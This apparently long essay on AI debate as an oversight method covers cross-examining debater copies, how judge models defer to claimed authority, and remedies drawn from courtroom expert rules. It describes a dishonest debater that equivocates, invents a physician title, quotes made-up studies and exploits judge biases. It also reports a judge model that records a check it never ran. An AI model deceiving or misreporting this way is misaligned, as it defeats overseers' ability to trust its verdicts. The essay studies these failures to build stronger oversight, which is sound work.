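A debater can defend an ambiguous claim *X* by switching between its two meanings, *X*₁ and *X*₂. If the opponent attacks *X* itself, the debater claims to have meant *X*₁, but if the opponent attacks the step from *X* to *Y*, the debater switches to *X*₂. In one puzzle about an iceberg containing an air bubble, a debater used "the iceberg" sometimes for the ice alone and sometimes for the ice and air together.

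To prevent this, Barnes and colleagues let a debater question a copy of its opponent, restored to the moment just after the opponent made the disputed claim. The copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since, so it can't choose whichever meaning would now help its side. The questioning happens outside the main debate, and the judge sees only the answers that a debater later quotes.

The same method works on technical language. Suppose the dishonest side in the warfarin debate writes that "the interaction is clinically negligible". The opponent asks several copies of that debater whether this refers only to the drugs' blood levels or also to the risk of bleeding. If they answer "only blood levels", the claim doesn't show that the combination is safe. If they answer "bleeding too", the claim is false, and the opponent can attack it. If they disagree, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction.

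In theory, cross-examination extends debate from problems in PSPACE, which the original proposal covered, to problems in NEXP. Some NEXP problems have exponentially long solutions, which no judge could read in full.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) applies the idea to debaters with realistic computing limits. One debater writes out a whole computation, the other points to a supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that step. Twenty yes-or-no choices are enough to pick out one step in a million, because 2²⁰ is about a million. In one of the paper's examples, a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. If its opponent objects to the exclusion of one study, people only have to judge whether that study was flawed.

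#### Exposing an invented qualification

In this invented exchange, the opponent in the warfarin debate questions three copies of the debater that wrote "Speaking as a board-certified physician, I prescribe this combination routinely." Each copy starts just after that sentence, and none sees the others' answers.

| Question | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is your specialty, and when did you gain certification? | Internal medicine, 2009 | Family medicine, 2014 | I am an AI model and have no certification |
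| How many patients did you give both drugs last year? | About 40 | Several hundred | None |
| Does your argument depend on your being a physician? | No, it rests on blood levels | No, the pharmacology is enough | No |

The opponent can then tell the judge, "Two of the three copies of my opponent claimed different specialties, and the third admitted to having none. All three agreed that the argument doesn't need the title." Asking whether the argument depends on the title is useful even if the copies tell a consistent story. If they say it doesn't, the judge can ignore the title without deciding whether it is genuine. If they say it does, the opponent can ask for proof of the title.

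More copies make a contradiction more likely. If a copy gives one answer with probability *q* and a single alternative otherwise, the chance that *k* independent copies contradict each other is

1 − *q*ᵏ − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

With *q* = 0.7, this is 42% for two copies, 83% for five and 97% for ten.

But honest debaters also make mistakes. If an honest model answers wrongly 2% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 50 answers will be wrong. Barnes and colleagues' proposed rules let debaters ask a question about ten times and choose which answer to show, so a dishonest opponent could present a rare mistake as typical. The protocol should therefore report how many copies of the model gave each answer, because one odd answer in 50 is much weaker evidence of dishonesty than three different answers from three copies.

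#### What the judge should do with a proven lie

Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so a debater caught lying should lose. This gives debaters a strong reason to tell the truth, but it can produce a wrong verdict when a debater invents a professional title while defending the right answer. If the model invents titles equally often when defending right and wrong answers, the judge should disregard them. A designer can discourage lying without distorting the verdict by deducting a penalty from the liar's reward and having the judge decide on the arguments.

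### What cross-examination can't expose

The main weakness of cross-examining copies of a debater is that they can all tell the same lie. If the debater writes "I have been board-certified in internal medicine since 2009" in its opening, every copy will have that sentence in its context and can repeat the details. Copies can also agree because they run with no randomness, or because the model learned one fixed life story in training. In debate theory, a consistent lie still fails because a false computation contains a wrong step that the judge can check, but a false biography may contain nothing that the judge can check without looking outside the debate.

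Cross-examination won't reveal blind spots shared by copies of the same model, because every copy will confirm the same mistake and the opponent will have no reason to object. It also won't discredit a real qualification, even when the debater who holds it is defending the wrong answer.

An expert style is harder to question than a title because a debater can adopt it without making a separate claim. The opponent can ask what a technical term means, but can't show that a debater has contradicted itself just because it sounds like a physician. Debaters can also evade questions. Barnes and colleagues respond that a debater who won't say whether a claim is true shouldn't be able to rely on it later, though they accept that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method.

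Some arguments are too long for either debater to check. The honest debater may know that such an argument contains a mistake but be unable to find it, and under the rules an argument counts as correct unless someone shows a flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a dishonest debater may be able to produce such an argument quickly even if refuting it would take exponentially long. They avoid the problem in their results only by assuming that a person with enough time could check the whole argument.

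The judge's own bias also remains. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow for human judgement that varies randomly from one answer to the next, but leave open what happens when it is wrong about particular kinds of question. Undue deference to experts is an error of that kind. Cross-examination might narrow the warfarin debate to whether a normal clotting test rules out stomach bleeding, but a judge that trusts physicians could still get that question wrong if it can see which side claimed to be a physician. The protocol should therefore remove that claim from the final step before the judge decides it.

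## Getting the judge to check claims

Cross-examination can narrow a debate to a single disputed step, but the judge still has to decide that step, either by checking the claim or by believing whoever made it. In the most direct experiment on this question, a critic helped only the judges that checked its claims. Telling judges to check claims or ignore authority has had mixed results, and judges with tools sometimes confirm the right answer and then defer to an expert anyway. A protocol is therefore safer if it makes checking a separate step that the judge can't skip.

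### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps a weaker judge tell a stronger model's correct answers from its incorrect ones. Three of their five model pairs worked on 976 competitive programming problems. The other two worked on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. A program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests, and a puzzle answer if it matched the target grid exactly. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer, so it needed help checking the answer rather than finding evidence.

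The baseline was consultancy, and debate added a critic. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages an F1 score for correct answers and another for incorrect ones:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For incorrect answers, precision is the share of the judge's rejections that are right, and recall is the share of incorrect answers the judge rejects. If 80% of answers are correct, a judge that approves everything has a macro-F1 of only 44%, because it rejects none of the incorrect answers.

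| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points of macro-F1 | Judge checked, in consultancy | Judge checked, in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
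| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more robust estimate. In all three pairs that gained, the judge's approvals of wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 points as a share of all verdicts, while its rejections of correct answers changed by less than 3 points.

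Debate helped only when the critic classified answers better than the judge did from the answer alone, and the judge treated the critic's speech as a claim to verify rather than testimony to summarise. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was at most about a point better than the judge. Consistent with the first condition, the gain shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 when the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the debaters' own model, because the new judge was already much better without a critic.

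The second condition failed in one case with the gpt-oss judge. A critic objected that a program gave the wrong output when its input, *n*, was 0. The judge wrote a table of checks and stated in one row that the program had a special case for 0 and printed the correct answer, 1. The program has no such case and prints 4, but the judge approved it with 99% confidence.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the three pairs that gained, verdicts after a full debate matched verdicts after the opening alone in 94% to 99% of cases. A designer who only wants to label answers could therefore drop the rebuttals, though they may still be useful in training, which the study didn't test. A second consultant did not help as much as a critic in the two pairs where the researchers tried one.

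The checking rates are less certain than the gains. Claude Opus read samples of the judges' correct verdicts and labeled each one by whether the judge had done its own work, but no human checked the labels. For the code problems, each rate comes from 51 to 89 verdicts and has a margin of error of about 10 to 13 points. Chance can't plausibly explain the fall from 82% to 31%, but it could explain much of the fall from 67% to 53%.

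Elasky and colleagues also caution that their finding is only a hypothesis, because it rests on five pairs. Both conditions held in the same three pairs and failed in the same two, so the data can't show whether either would be enough alone. The judges that gained also checked nearly everything before a critic appeared, which suggests that checking depends more on the judge model than on the protocol. An auditor should measure both conditions on a sample of questions with known answers before relying on a critic.

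### Checking quotations against their source

A debater who cites an authority asks the judge to trust someone outside the debate. Courts have the same problem with textbooks. The hearsay rule generally excludes statements made outside court when a side offers them as proof of what they assert, partly because nobody can cross-examine the author. Rule 803(18) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for "learned treatises", including periodicals and pamphlets. As printed in the U.S. Code (2013), the rule has three safeguards:

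- An expert witness must have relied on the passage, or the other side must have put it to an expert in cross-examination.
- An expert's testimony or admission must establish that the publication is a reliable authority, unless the court recognises this itself.
- A lawyer may read the passage to the jury, but the jury doesn't receive the publication as an exhibit.

The committee that drafted the rule thought such works fairly trustworthy, because their authors write for professionals who will expose mistakes. It worried more that jurors would misunderstand or misapply a passage without an expert to explain it. The rule also stops experts from avoiding awkward questions by refusing to recognise a textbook, since another expert can vouch for it. But a side's own expert can also vouch for a poor source. *Dealing with the Problem of Unreliable Evidence Admitted Under a Literal Interpretation*,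 a law review article, discusses unreliable evidence admitted this way under a literal reading of the rule.

In the debate counterpart, software compares each quotation with the source and marks exact matches as verified. Michael and colleagues used this method in their debates about stories, as did Khan, Hughes and colleagues in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). In experiments of this kind, debate beat consultancy when the judge couldn't read the story. Elasky and colleagues point out that the advantage weakens when the judge can read it, so some of the benefit comes from giving the judge evidence rather than from better checking.

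A verified quotation proves only that the words appear in the source. Suppose the debater defending the wrong answer about warfarin quotes an invented study: "Ibuprofen produced no significant change in INR." The quotation could be exact and still mislead the judge in several ways:

- The study may be badly designed, or its authors may have withdrawn it.
- The next sentence may report more stomach bleeding among patients who took both drugs.
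- Ten other studies may have found the opposite.
- An unchanged INR, the clotting test, doesn't rule out stomach bleeding.

Software can't settle any of these points by matching text. Courts rely on an expert to explain the passage, while a debate has to rely mainly on the opponent. The protocol should therefore give both debaters the full source and show the judge the text around each quotation. Courts keep the publication from the jury, but a judge model needs the surrounding text to detect what a debater's selection leaves out.

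The mark could also mislead a judge, who may read "verified" as an endorsement of the claim. That would be another gatekeeper effect. The label "exact quotation" is safer. An auditor can test for this misreading by showing the judge genuine but irrelevant quotations with and without the mark.

### Instructions and warnings

The easiest way to encourage checking is to ask for it. Trial judges instruct jurors on how to weigh evidence, but the instructions may not help much. In the robbery trial experiments, where an expert's explanation of memory had helped jurors, Penrod and Cutler found that the judge's instructions on evaluating eyewitness evidence did not help.

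Instructions don't reliably stop AI models from deferring either. In *GradeTrap*, Dessai (2026) gave three models images of worksheets about practical dilemmas. The prompt told the models to solve each problem independently and ignore any official answer key in the image. The models chose a conflicting answer 5.4% of the time when the worksheet labelled it "alternative answer" and 24.9% of the time when it labelled the same answer "official answer key". The effect was about 23 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 and 6 points for GPT-5.6 Luna.

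Both answers to each dilemma were defensible, so these results measure switching rather than error. Dessai also didn't run a version without the instruction, so the instruction may have reduced the effect without removing it.

Warnings about a specific bias have done better in some tests. Yin and colleagues found that a warning about authority bias raised accuracy from 71.2% to 82.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 51.0% to 74.8% for Gemma 4 26B. It also helped Claude Opus 4.6. But a judge that simply distrusted citations would also have scored well in their test.

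They also had the judge review its own verdict for bias. Of the 106 questions that Claude got wrong without help, the warning corrected 62 and the review only 28. In a typical failure, the reviewing model identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but still classified the verdict as unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. A protocol should therefore have the judge check whether the claim is true, rather than whether its verdict was biased.

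*Grounded but Not Immune* measured both the benefit and the drawback of a warning. Its judges, which had tools to inspect an AI agent's work, read a note claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the work. The note always contradicted the verdict the judge had reached without it, so it was false when the judge had been right and true when the judge had been wrong. The warning told the judge that earlier reviews might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion from the evidence.

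The table gives results for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The last column applies them to a judge that is right 80% of the time without a note.

| Safeguard | Right verdicts that a false note overturned | Wrong verdicts that a true note corrected | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | 72% |
| One-line warning | 5% | 12% | 78% |
| Checklist requiring evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% | 71% |
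| Written lessons from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% | 76% |
| Second pass that reviews rejections | 16% | 29% | 73% |

The warning prevented most of the harm but also more than half of the useful corrections. Much of its effect therefore came from making the judge more sceptical. If these rates held for weaker judges, the warning would lower the accuracy of any judge that was right less than about 58% of the time on its own. No safeguard in the table brings the judge back to 80%, its accuracy without the note. The figures may also be optimistic, because the researchers wrote the warning knowing what kind of note the judge would see.

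A warning can even lower accuracy when there is nothing to warn about. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added debiasing prompts to small Qwen3 models that chose between two answers. When there was no misleading cue, the prompts lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 66.2% to 40.9% on one set of questions and from 77.0% to 75.4% on another. Guessing would score 50%, so the larger drop probably reflects some failure to answer properly as well as poorer judgement.

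When an authority supported the wrong answer, the same prompts raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 70.4% to 77.3% but lowered the larger model's from 73.1% to 65.6%. A designer therefore has to test a warning on the judge that will receive it.

### Checklists, training and questions

A checklist gives the judge specific steps instead of a general instruction to be cautious. The one in the table required the judge to work out the criteria for success, cite something it had observed for each, and pass the work only if it had evidence for all of them. This checklist barely reduced the harm from false notes. A judge can complete a checklist while believing the note, as the gpt-oss judge did when it recorded a check in its table that it hadn't made.

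Elasky and colleagues found that detailed checking instructions can also lead a judge to invent problems. Their original prompt told the judge to trace an example itself, to distrust the proposer's defence and to name a failing input before rejecting a program. In one debate, the proposer and critic both approved a correct program, but the Qwen judge rejected it for a bug that a line of the program explicitly prevented. Removing these instructions, along with one that told the judge to approve when in doubt, raised the Qwen3.5-35B judge's macro-F1 by 8 points in consultancy but hardly changed it in debate.

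The same change lowered the gpt-oss-20B judge's score by 2 to 7 points in every format. Some of that loss came from verdicts that were laid out incorrectly, since the longer prompt had apparently helped this judge structure its answers. No version of the prompt was best for both judges.

Training has had mixed results with people. In Kovera and McAuliff's experiment, scientific training helped trial judges with only one of the three flaws. Wang and colleagues trained AI models with reinforcement learning. They added to each question a claim about what most people believed, and the claim supported the right answer half the time. They rewarded the model for correct answers and penalized it for following the claim to a wrong one. Because the claim gave no information about which answer was right, the model could gain only by working on the question.

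On new subjects, this training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 70.1% to 83.3% when the crowd was wrong. The benefit carried over only weakly to authority, which the training hadn't included. Accuracy rose from 73.1% to 75.6% when the authority was wrong and from 82.5% to 87.9% when it was right.

The balance between true and false claims mattered. When the crowd was always wrong in training, the model learned to resist it even when the crowd was right. The share of answers that stayed the same after the researchers added a correct claim fell from 90.4% to 71.2%. Training a judge only on bogus experts would probably teach it to distrust all experts.

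Another method trained models to imitate examples of independent reasoning, but it mostly taught them to use the language of independence. In a sample of 50 responses, 89% used such language but only 12% contained a check. An auditor should therefore count the checks in a judge's responses and ignore its statements about independence.

Letting the fact-finder ask questions seems to help less. Some courts let jurors submit questions for witnesses, and a debate protocol can let the judge question the debaters between rounds. In preliminary experiments, Elasky and colleagues found that this had no significant effect on accuracy, as Khan and colleagues had found earlier. One likely reason is that a judge, like a cross-examining lawyer, has to suspect a flaw before it can ask about it.

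### Tools that run the check

Being able to run programs would have prevented both of the invented checks above, because the judge would not have had to imagine the output. But a tool helps only if the judge accepts the result. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, four judges could run code, query databases and inspect files, yet a false expert note overturned up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the task.

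In between 67% and 75% of these reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated as before, reached the right conclusion and then changed its verdict to match the note. The smaller open models more often invented evidence or stopped looking once they found something that seemed to support the note.

The Claude judges also changed correct verdicts more often in runs where they took more steps. The extra steps may not have caused the reversals, since difficult cases may both take more steps and leave more room for doubt. Either way, telling these judges to look harder is unlikely to solve the problem.

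A better option is for the protocol to turn a critic's assertion into a question before the judge sees it. A note asserting that the work contained a particular kind of error influenced Sonnet 4.6 far more than one asking it to check for that error. Judges may also discard a correct result in favour of an expert's view, so the protocol should record the result of each check before the judge learns what anyone else concluded.

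### A procedure for the judge

These findings suggest a procedure with five steps:

1. Find the claim on which the verdict depends and rewrite it as a question, without saying who made it.
2. Choose a test that would come out differently if the claim were true than if it were false. Write down what each result would mean before running it.
3. Give the question and the materials to a separate copy of the judge that hasn't seen the debate. It runs the program, opens the source or does the calculation.
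4. Record the result and base the verdict on it. The judge can set the result aside only by identifying a fault in the test, and must then run a corrected one.
5. If no test is possible, mark the claim as unchecked. The judge can still weigh the argument, but gives no extra credit for the title or confidence of whoever made it.

The second step adapts a suggestion by Elasky and colleagues that judges name the strongest check for distinguishing the two sides' accounts. The table applies the procedure to the critique that the gpt-oss judge dismissed. The problem gives a distance *n* and asks for the smallest number of points to block on a grid.

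| Step | Applied to the critique |
|---|---|
| 1. Ask a question | What should the program print when *n* is 0, and what does it print? |
| 2. Choose a test | Work out the answer from the problem statement, then run the program with 0 as its input. If the numbers differ, the program is wrong. If they match, this objection fails. |
| 3. Run it | The answer should be 1, because only the origin needs blocking. The program prints 4. |
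| 4. Decide | The program is incorrect. |
| 5. Mark as unchecked | Not needed |

The critic had claimed that the program prints 0, which is also wrong. A judge that tested only that statement might have dismissed a sound objection because of a mistaken detail. The first step avoids this because its question is whether the program's output is correct.

Running the program shows what it prints, but the judge still has to work out what it should print, and could get that wrong. The warfarin debate requires more judgement, because the separate copy would have to find a reliable reference on whether a normal clotting test rules out stomach bleeding, and interpret it correctly.

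An auditor can test the procedure with equal numbers of sound and mistaken critiques, each attributed to an expert in one version and to nobody in another. The procedure works if the judge accepts more of the sound critiques and fewer of the mistaken ones than it did without the procedure, and if attributing a critique to an expert changes neither acceptance rate.

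## Neutral experts, joint statements and panels of judges

In the procedure above, a copy of the judge that took no part in the debate makes the decisive check. Courts have other ways to change who speaks or who decides. A trial judge can appoint a neutral expert, opposing experts can jointly list their disagreements, and a group can give the verdict. A debate designer can copy all three, but they help only if the extra experts or judges don't repeat the errors they are meant to correct.

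### Court-appointed experts

Under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a trial judge may appoint an expert both sides agree on or one the judge picks. The expert must report any findings to both sides. Either side may cross-examine the expert and still call its own experts. The trial judge decides whether the jury learns that the expert was court-appointed.

The main argument for appointing neutral experts is that hired ones tend to support whoever pays them. *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts* (Robertson and Yokum, 2012) describes how lawyers choose experts, coach them and keep paying them only while their opinions help. It cites a comparison from asbestos cases, in which radiologists working for plaintiffs' lawyers found abnormalities 95.9% of the time and a second group, working for defence lawyers, found them 4.5% of the time. The second figure may therefore be biased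 too.

Even so, American trial judges almost never appoint experts. Robertson and Yokum attribute this to culture and cost, since lawyers in an adversarial system expect to present their own evidence and somebody has to pay for another witness. A debate designer can add a third model to every debate cheaply and without resistance from lawyers. But when a single neutral expert makes a mistake, it reaches the fact-finder with the court's authority behind it.

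### Experts who don't know which side asked

Robertson, in *The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution*, recommends a different kind of neutral expert, whom one side pays for but cannot influence. The procedure has four steps:

1. One side asks an intermediary for an opinion and doesn't have to tell the other side.
2. The intermediary picks an expert without favouring either side, for example at random from a screened list.
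3. The expert studies the case and gives an opinion without knowing which side asked.
4. If the opinion is unfavourable, the side can keep it private and hire an ordinary expert. If the side uses a favourable opinion, it must disclose every other blinded opinion it obtained on that question.

The disclosure rule stops a side from asking one expert after another until somebody agrees. Suppose each blinded expert is right 80% of the time. One favourable opinion then has a likelihood ratio of 4, so it should raise a fact-finder's confidence from 50% to 80%. If a side could secretly consult up to five experts, it would find a favourable one 67% of the time when it was wrong and nearly always when it was right. The ratio would drop to about 1.5 and the warranted confidence to 60%. The Civil Jury Project's *Blinded Experts* promotes a stricter version, in which a side that receives an unfavourable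 opinion can't ask for another blinded expert.

Robertson sees an advantage over a single court-appointed expert when both sides use the procedure. If the appointed expert is right 80% of the time, the fact-finder hears a wrong opinion in 20% of cases. If each side instead consults its own blinded expert, equally accurate and with independent errors, then in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases only the wrong side gets support, and in 64% only the right side does. In the other 32%, both sides have support or neither does, and the fact-finder has to rely on the rest of the evidence. The advantage disappears if both experts are copies of one model that make the same mistakes, because both will support the wrong side in 20% of cases.

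#### The effect on jurors

Robertson and Yokum showed 275 mock jurors a video of a staged medical malpractice trial in which each side had a medical expert. They randomly varied whether the plaintiff's expert, the defendant's expert or neither was blinded. When neither was blinded, 46% of jurors found the doctor negligent. A blinded expert doubled the odds of a favourable verdict for the side that had one, and moved simulated damages by more than $100,000.

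Starting from 46%, doubling the odds gives about 63% and halving them gives about 30%, so moving the blinded expert from one side to the other would shift verdicts by roughly 33 percentage points. The doctor in the staged case had been negligent, so the blinded expert made jurors more accurate when testifying for the plaintiff and less accurate when testifying for the defendant.

*Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses* (2016) extended the research to group deliberation and criminal trials. Blinding greatly affected what civil jurors said to each other and made the experts more credible, though other case facts and jurors' cultural values also mattered a great deal. In a criminal trial, a blinded expert for the defence made a not-guilty verdict more likely, but a blinded expert for the prosecution did not similarly help its case.

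#### Whether blinding makes experts more accurate

Jurors are right to trust blinded experts more only if blinding improves the experts' opinions. Wong, Aharoni and colleagues (2015) tested this in *The Potential of Blind Collaborative Justice* with 580 members of scientific societies, more than half of whom had been expert witnesses. Participants estimated the probability that a defendant had used a stairwell, given that few people use it and that a test detects 99% of those who do. The right answer was 50%.

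Among those who answered without help, 88% were wrong. Wong and colleagues found no advantage from blinding. The average error was 32.6 percentage points for those who thought they were working for the defence, 34.8 for those who thought they were working for the prosecution and 33.6 for those who didn't know which side they were working for. Most of the errors probably came from faulty statistics rather than loyalty to a client, and blinding doesn't correct faulty statistics.

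Participants with advanced science degrees were more confident than the rest but no more accurate, and experienced expert witnesses were less accurate than people who had never testified.

### Neutrality as a credential

A neutral expert removes one source of bias but adds a credential cue that is probably more persuasive than a title. A debater who says "Speaking as a board-certified physician" has an obvious stake in the verdict, so the judge has less reason to doubt "An independent reviewer found the combination safe," which seems to come from someone with no stake.

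A reviewer can mislead a judge without intending to. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 judge models assessed answers with and without explanations. An ordinary explanation made them reject wrong answers 12.7 percentage points less often on average, and one written to persuade reduced rejections by 12.5 points. A sincere reviewer who gives a clear explanation for a wrong answer may therefore mislead judges as much as an advocate would, and may not face an opponent as an advocate does.

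Overrating the reviewer makes this worse. In an earlier example, a judge that was 90% confident in an answer remained 69% confident after a critic with 80% accuracy objected. Suppose the word "neutral" leads the judge to treat the same critic as 95% accurate. The objection then divides the judge's odds by 19 instead of 4, and the judge's confidence falls to 32%. If the original answer was right, the judge now wrongly rejects it because of the label.

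A designer can build a blinded reviewer for a debate by giving the question and its sources to a model from a different developer. The reviewer answers before the debate begins, without learning which debater will defend which answer. The protocol, rather than either debater, should request the review and log every run, so that neither debater can collect several reviews and present only a favourable one. Both debaters should then be able to challenge the review, as both sides can in court.

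The protocol should describe the reviewer by its measured accuracy on similar questions and avoid the words "neutral", "independent" and "expert". It could also withhold the review from the judge and combine the judge's and reviewer's probabilities afterwards, as with a verified credential.

An auditor can test the label's effect by showing the judge the same reviews, half of them wrong, under different descriptions of the reviewer: "another model", "a model that doesn't know which side asked" and "a reviewer appointed by the protocol". The last description may also produce a gatekeeper effect. A more impressive description does harm if it lowers the judge's accuracy on wrong reviews by more than it raises accuracy on correct ones.

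### Joint statements of what is in dispute

Australian courts developed concurrent expert evidence, which lawyers nickname "hot-tubbing". Opposing experts meet before the trial and write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they dispute and why. At the trial they give evidence together, and can answer and question each other on the disputed points. These trials often have no jury, so the judge also decides the facts.

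In a joint statement for the warfarin debate, both sides might agree that the drugs barely change each other's levels in the blood, that clotting tests usually stay in range, and that ibuprofen irritates the stomach lining. They would dispute only whether a normal clotting test rules out a higher risk of serious bleeding, so the judge could concentrate on that question. The physician sentence doesn't belong in the statement, because it isn't about the drugs.

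#### Models that try to agree

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a related method on AI models. Two consultants start with different answers. In each of up to five turns, they identify the main point on which they differ, reconsider it, and either keep their own answer or adopt the other's. The discussion ends when they agree. In the comparison debates, both must defend their original answers throughout.

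The test used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which exactly one consultant started with the right answer. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, and all the models are well behind today's best. The last row of the table shows the score from ignoring the arguments and always choosing the consultant that was right more often on each set of questions.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average accuracy |
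|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments, with no exchange | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Always choosing the better consultant | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 percentage points on average, but mostly because of one pair of consultants. Trusting the better consultant would have done slightly better than disagreement resolution. A designer would need track records from other questions to know which consultant was better, but the comparison shows how useful a measured record can be when the judge can't follow the arguments.

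Jiang and colleagues also tested judges of different strength, using only the GPT-4o and Claude pair. Compared with debate, disagreement resolution raised the weakest judges' accuracy by an average of 6.3 points but lowered accuracy for the two stronger groups by 3.7 and 2.8 points. The researchers suggest that stronger judges can learn something from the conflict that is lost when the consultants settle it among themselves.

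The consultants agreed in at least 96% of these discussions on every set of questions, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, then accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. Its accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on whether the consultants had agreed on the right answer. The reported accuracies imply that about 40% of the discussions with GPT-4o and Claude ended in what Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, where both consultants settle on the wrong answer. GPT-4o was especially easy to sway and switched to the other answer in 86% of its turns.

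"Both experts agree" is another credential cue for a judge, and GPT-4o-mini almost never questioned it. The study also assumes that the consultants are honest and offers no protection if they aren't. The courtroom version is safer in this respect because the experts only narrow the dispute and someone else still decides it.

#### Passing on the reasons

The stairwell experiment also tested the effect of an expert consensus. A panel of 12 researchers with doctorates exchanged answers and reasons anonymously. Ten chose the right answer, 50%, at the start, and all 12 chose it after a second round. Wong and colleagues then told participants the panel's unanimous answer but not its reasons. Among people who had already answered, the average error fell only from 33.7 to 27.7 percentage points.

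The panel members had seen each other's reasoning, but the participants saw only a conclusion and a description of who had reached it. That may be why the consensus helped the participants so little, though the experiment didn't test the reasons separately. It also didn't test a panel that was unanimously wrong, so it can't show whether people would have followed a mistaken consensus just as readily.

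Two debaters could produce a joint statement by marking each of their opponent's claims as accepted, disputed or in need of qualification. Both should keep their assigned answers so that neither can end the debate by conceding. The judge reads the disputed claims and each side's reasons, with no names attached. Agreement between copies of one model is weak evidence that a claim is true, so the debate protocol should also send a sample of the accepted claims for checking.

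### Panels of judges

A jury spreads the decision across several people, and a debate protocol can do the same with several judges. Carro and colleagues compared single judges with groups in debates about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. The researchers selected human judges with roughly that balance and wrote the belief into the instructions for model judges.

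The table gives accuracy before the debate and at the end. A weighted vote gives confident judges more weight. Each model panel here contains three copies of Claude Sonnet 4.

| Decision by | People | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 41.3% → 57.6% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| Majority vote | 43.1% → 62.5% | 50.5% → 53.8% |
| Weighted vote | 45.8% → 65.3% | 52.5% → 55.3% |
| Discussion, then individual verdicts | 52.0% → 62.2% | 51.1% → 50.0% |

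Weighted voting gave people the highest final accuracy, but most of the 19-point rise came from reading the debate, since single judges improved by 16 points without any vote. The reported percentages are consistent with 72 group decisions. With so few decisions, the difference between 65.3% and 57.6% has a margin of error of about 15 points and could easily be due to chance. Discussion did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% just after the debate and 62.2% after they talked.

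Human judges' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy. Across the single-judge and discussion experiments, 61.3% of verdicts after the debate were right, compared with 75.0% of those from judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100.

None of the voting rules significantly helped the models, though the experiment's design made that likely. Carro and colleagues gave the false belief to two of the three judges in half the panels and to one in the rest. A majority vote would be right about half the time unless the debate changed some judges' minds, which it rarely did. The experiment shows that voting doesn't correct a panel whose majority starts out misled, but it is weaker evidence about panels whose members make different mistakes.

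#### Discussion among models

Requiring the copies of Claude to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% after the debate to 44.0%. Accuracy fell even on panels whose majority began with the true belief, from 92.6% to 81.9%. When consensus wasn't required, outnumbered judges abandoned right answers 25.8% of the time and wrong ones only 17.7% of the time, even though those with right answers had been more confident.

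Panels that mixed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did better. With seven judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and outnumbered judges gave up wrong answers more often than right ones. This was the only clear benefit of using a group of models in the study. The mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so the gain may not come entirely from mixing models. The study didn't test voting in mixed panels, which may be more promising.

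Mock-jury research by Salerno and colleagues suggests that discussion is likely to help when judges have a specific flaw to point out to each other. After cross-examination had exposed the flaws in one expert's study, discussion in six-person juries lowered that expert's credibility from 4.5 to 3.5 out of 6 and raised the other expert's from 4.5 to 5.1. The copies of Claude, by contrast, had read the same debate and differed mainly in what their instructions told them to believe.

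### Why voting fails when judges share a bias

Debaters can exploit a judge's errors when those errors are systematic. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that such errors could let dishonest debaters win. The paper argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce this risk, but that juries with shared biases would not. It also puts more weight on the worst case, the claims a dishonest debater could steer the debate towards, than on average accuracy.

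Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time in ordinary debates, but only 40% of the time when the wrong side claims to be a physician. Within each kind of debate, the judges' errors are independent. In the last column, the wrong side makes this claim in a quarter of debates.

| Judges voting | Ordinary debates | Wrong side claims the title | All debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 70% |
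| 3 | 90% | 35% | 76% |
| 7 | 97% | 29% | 80% |
| 101 | Nearly 100% | 2% | About 75% |

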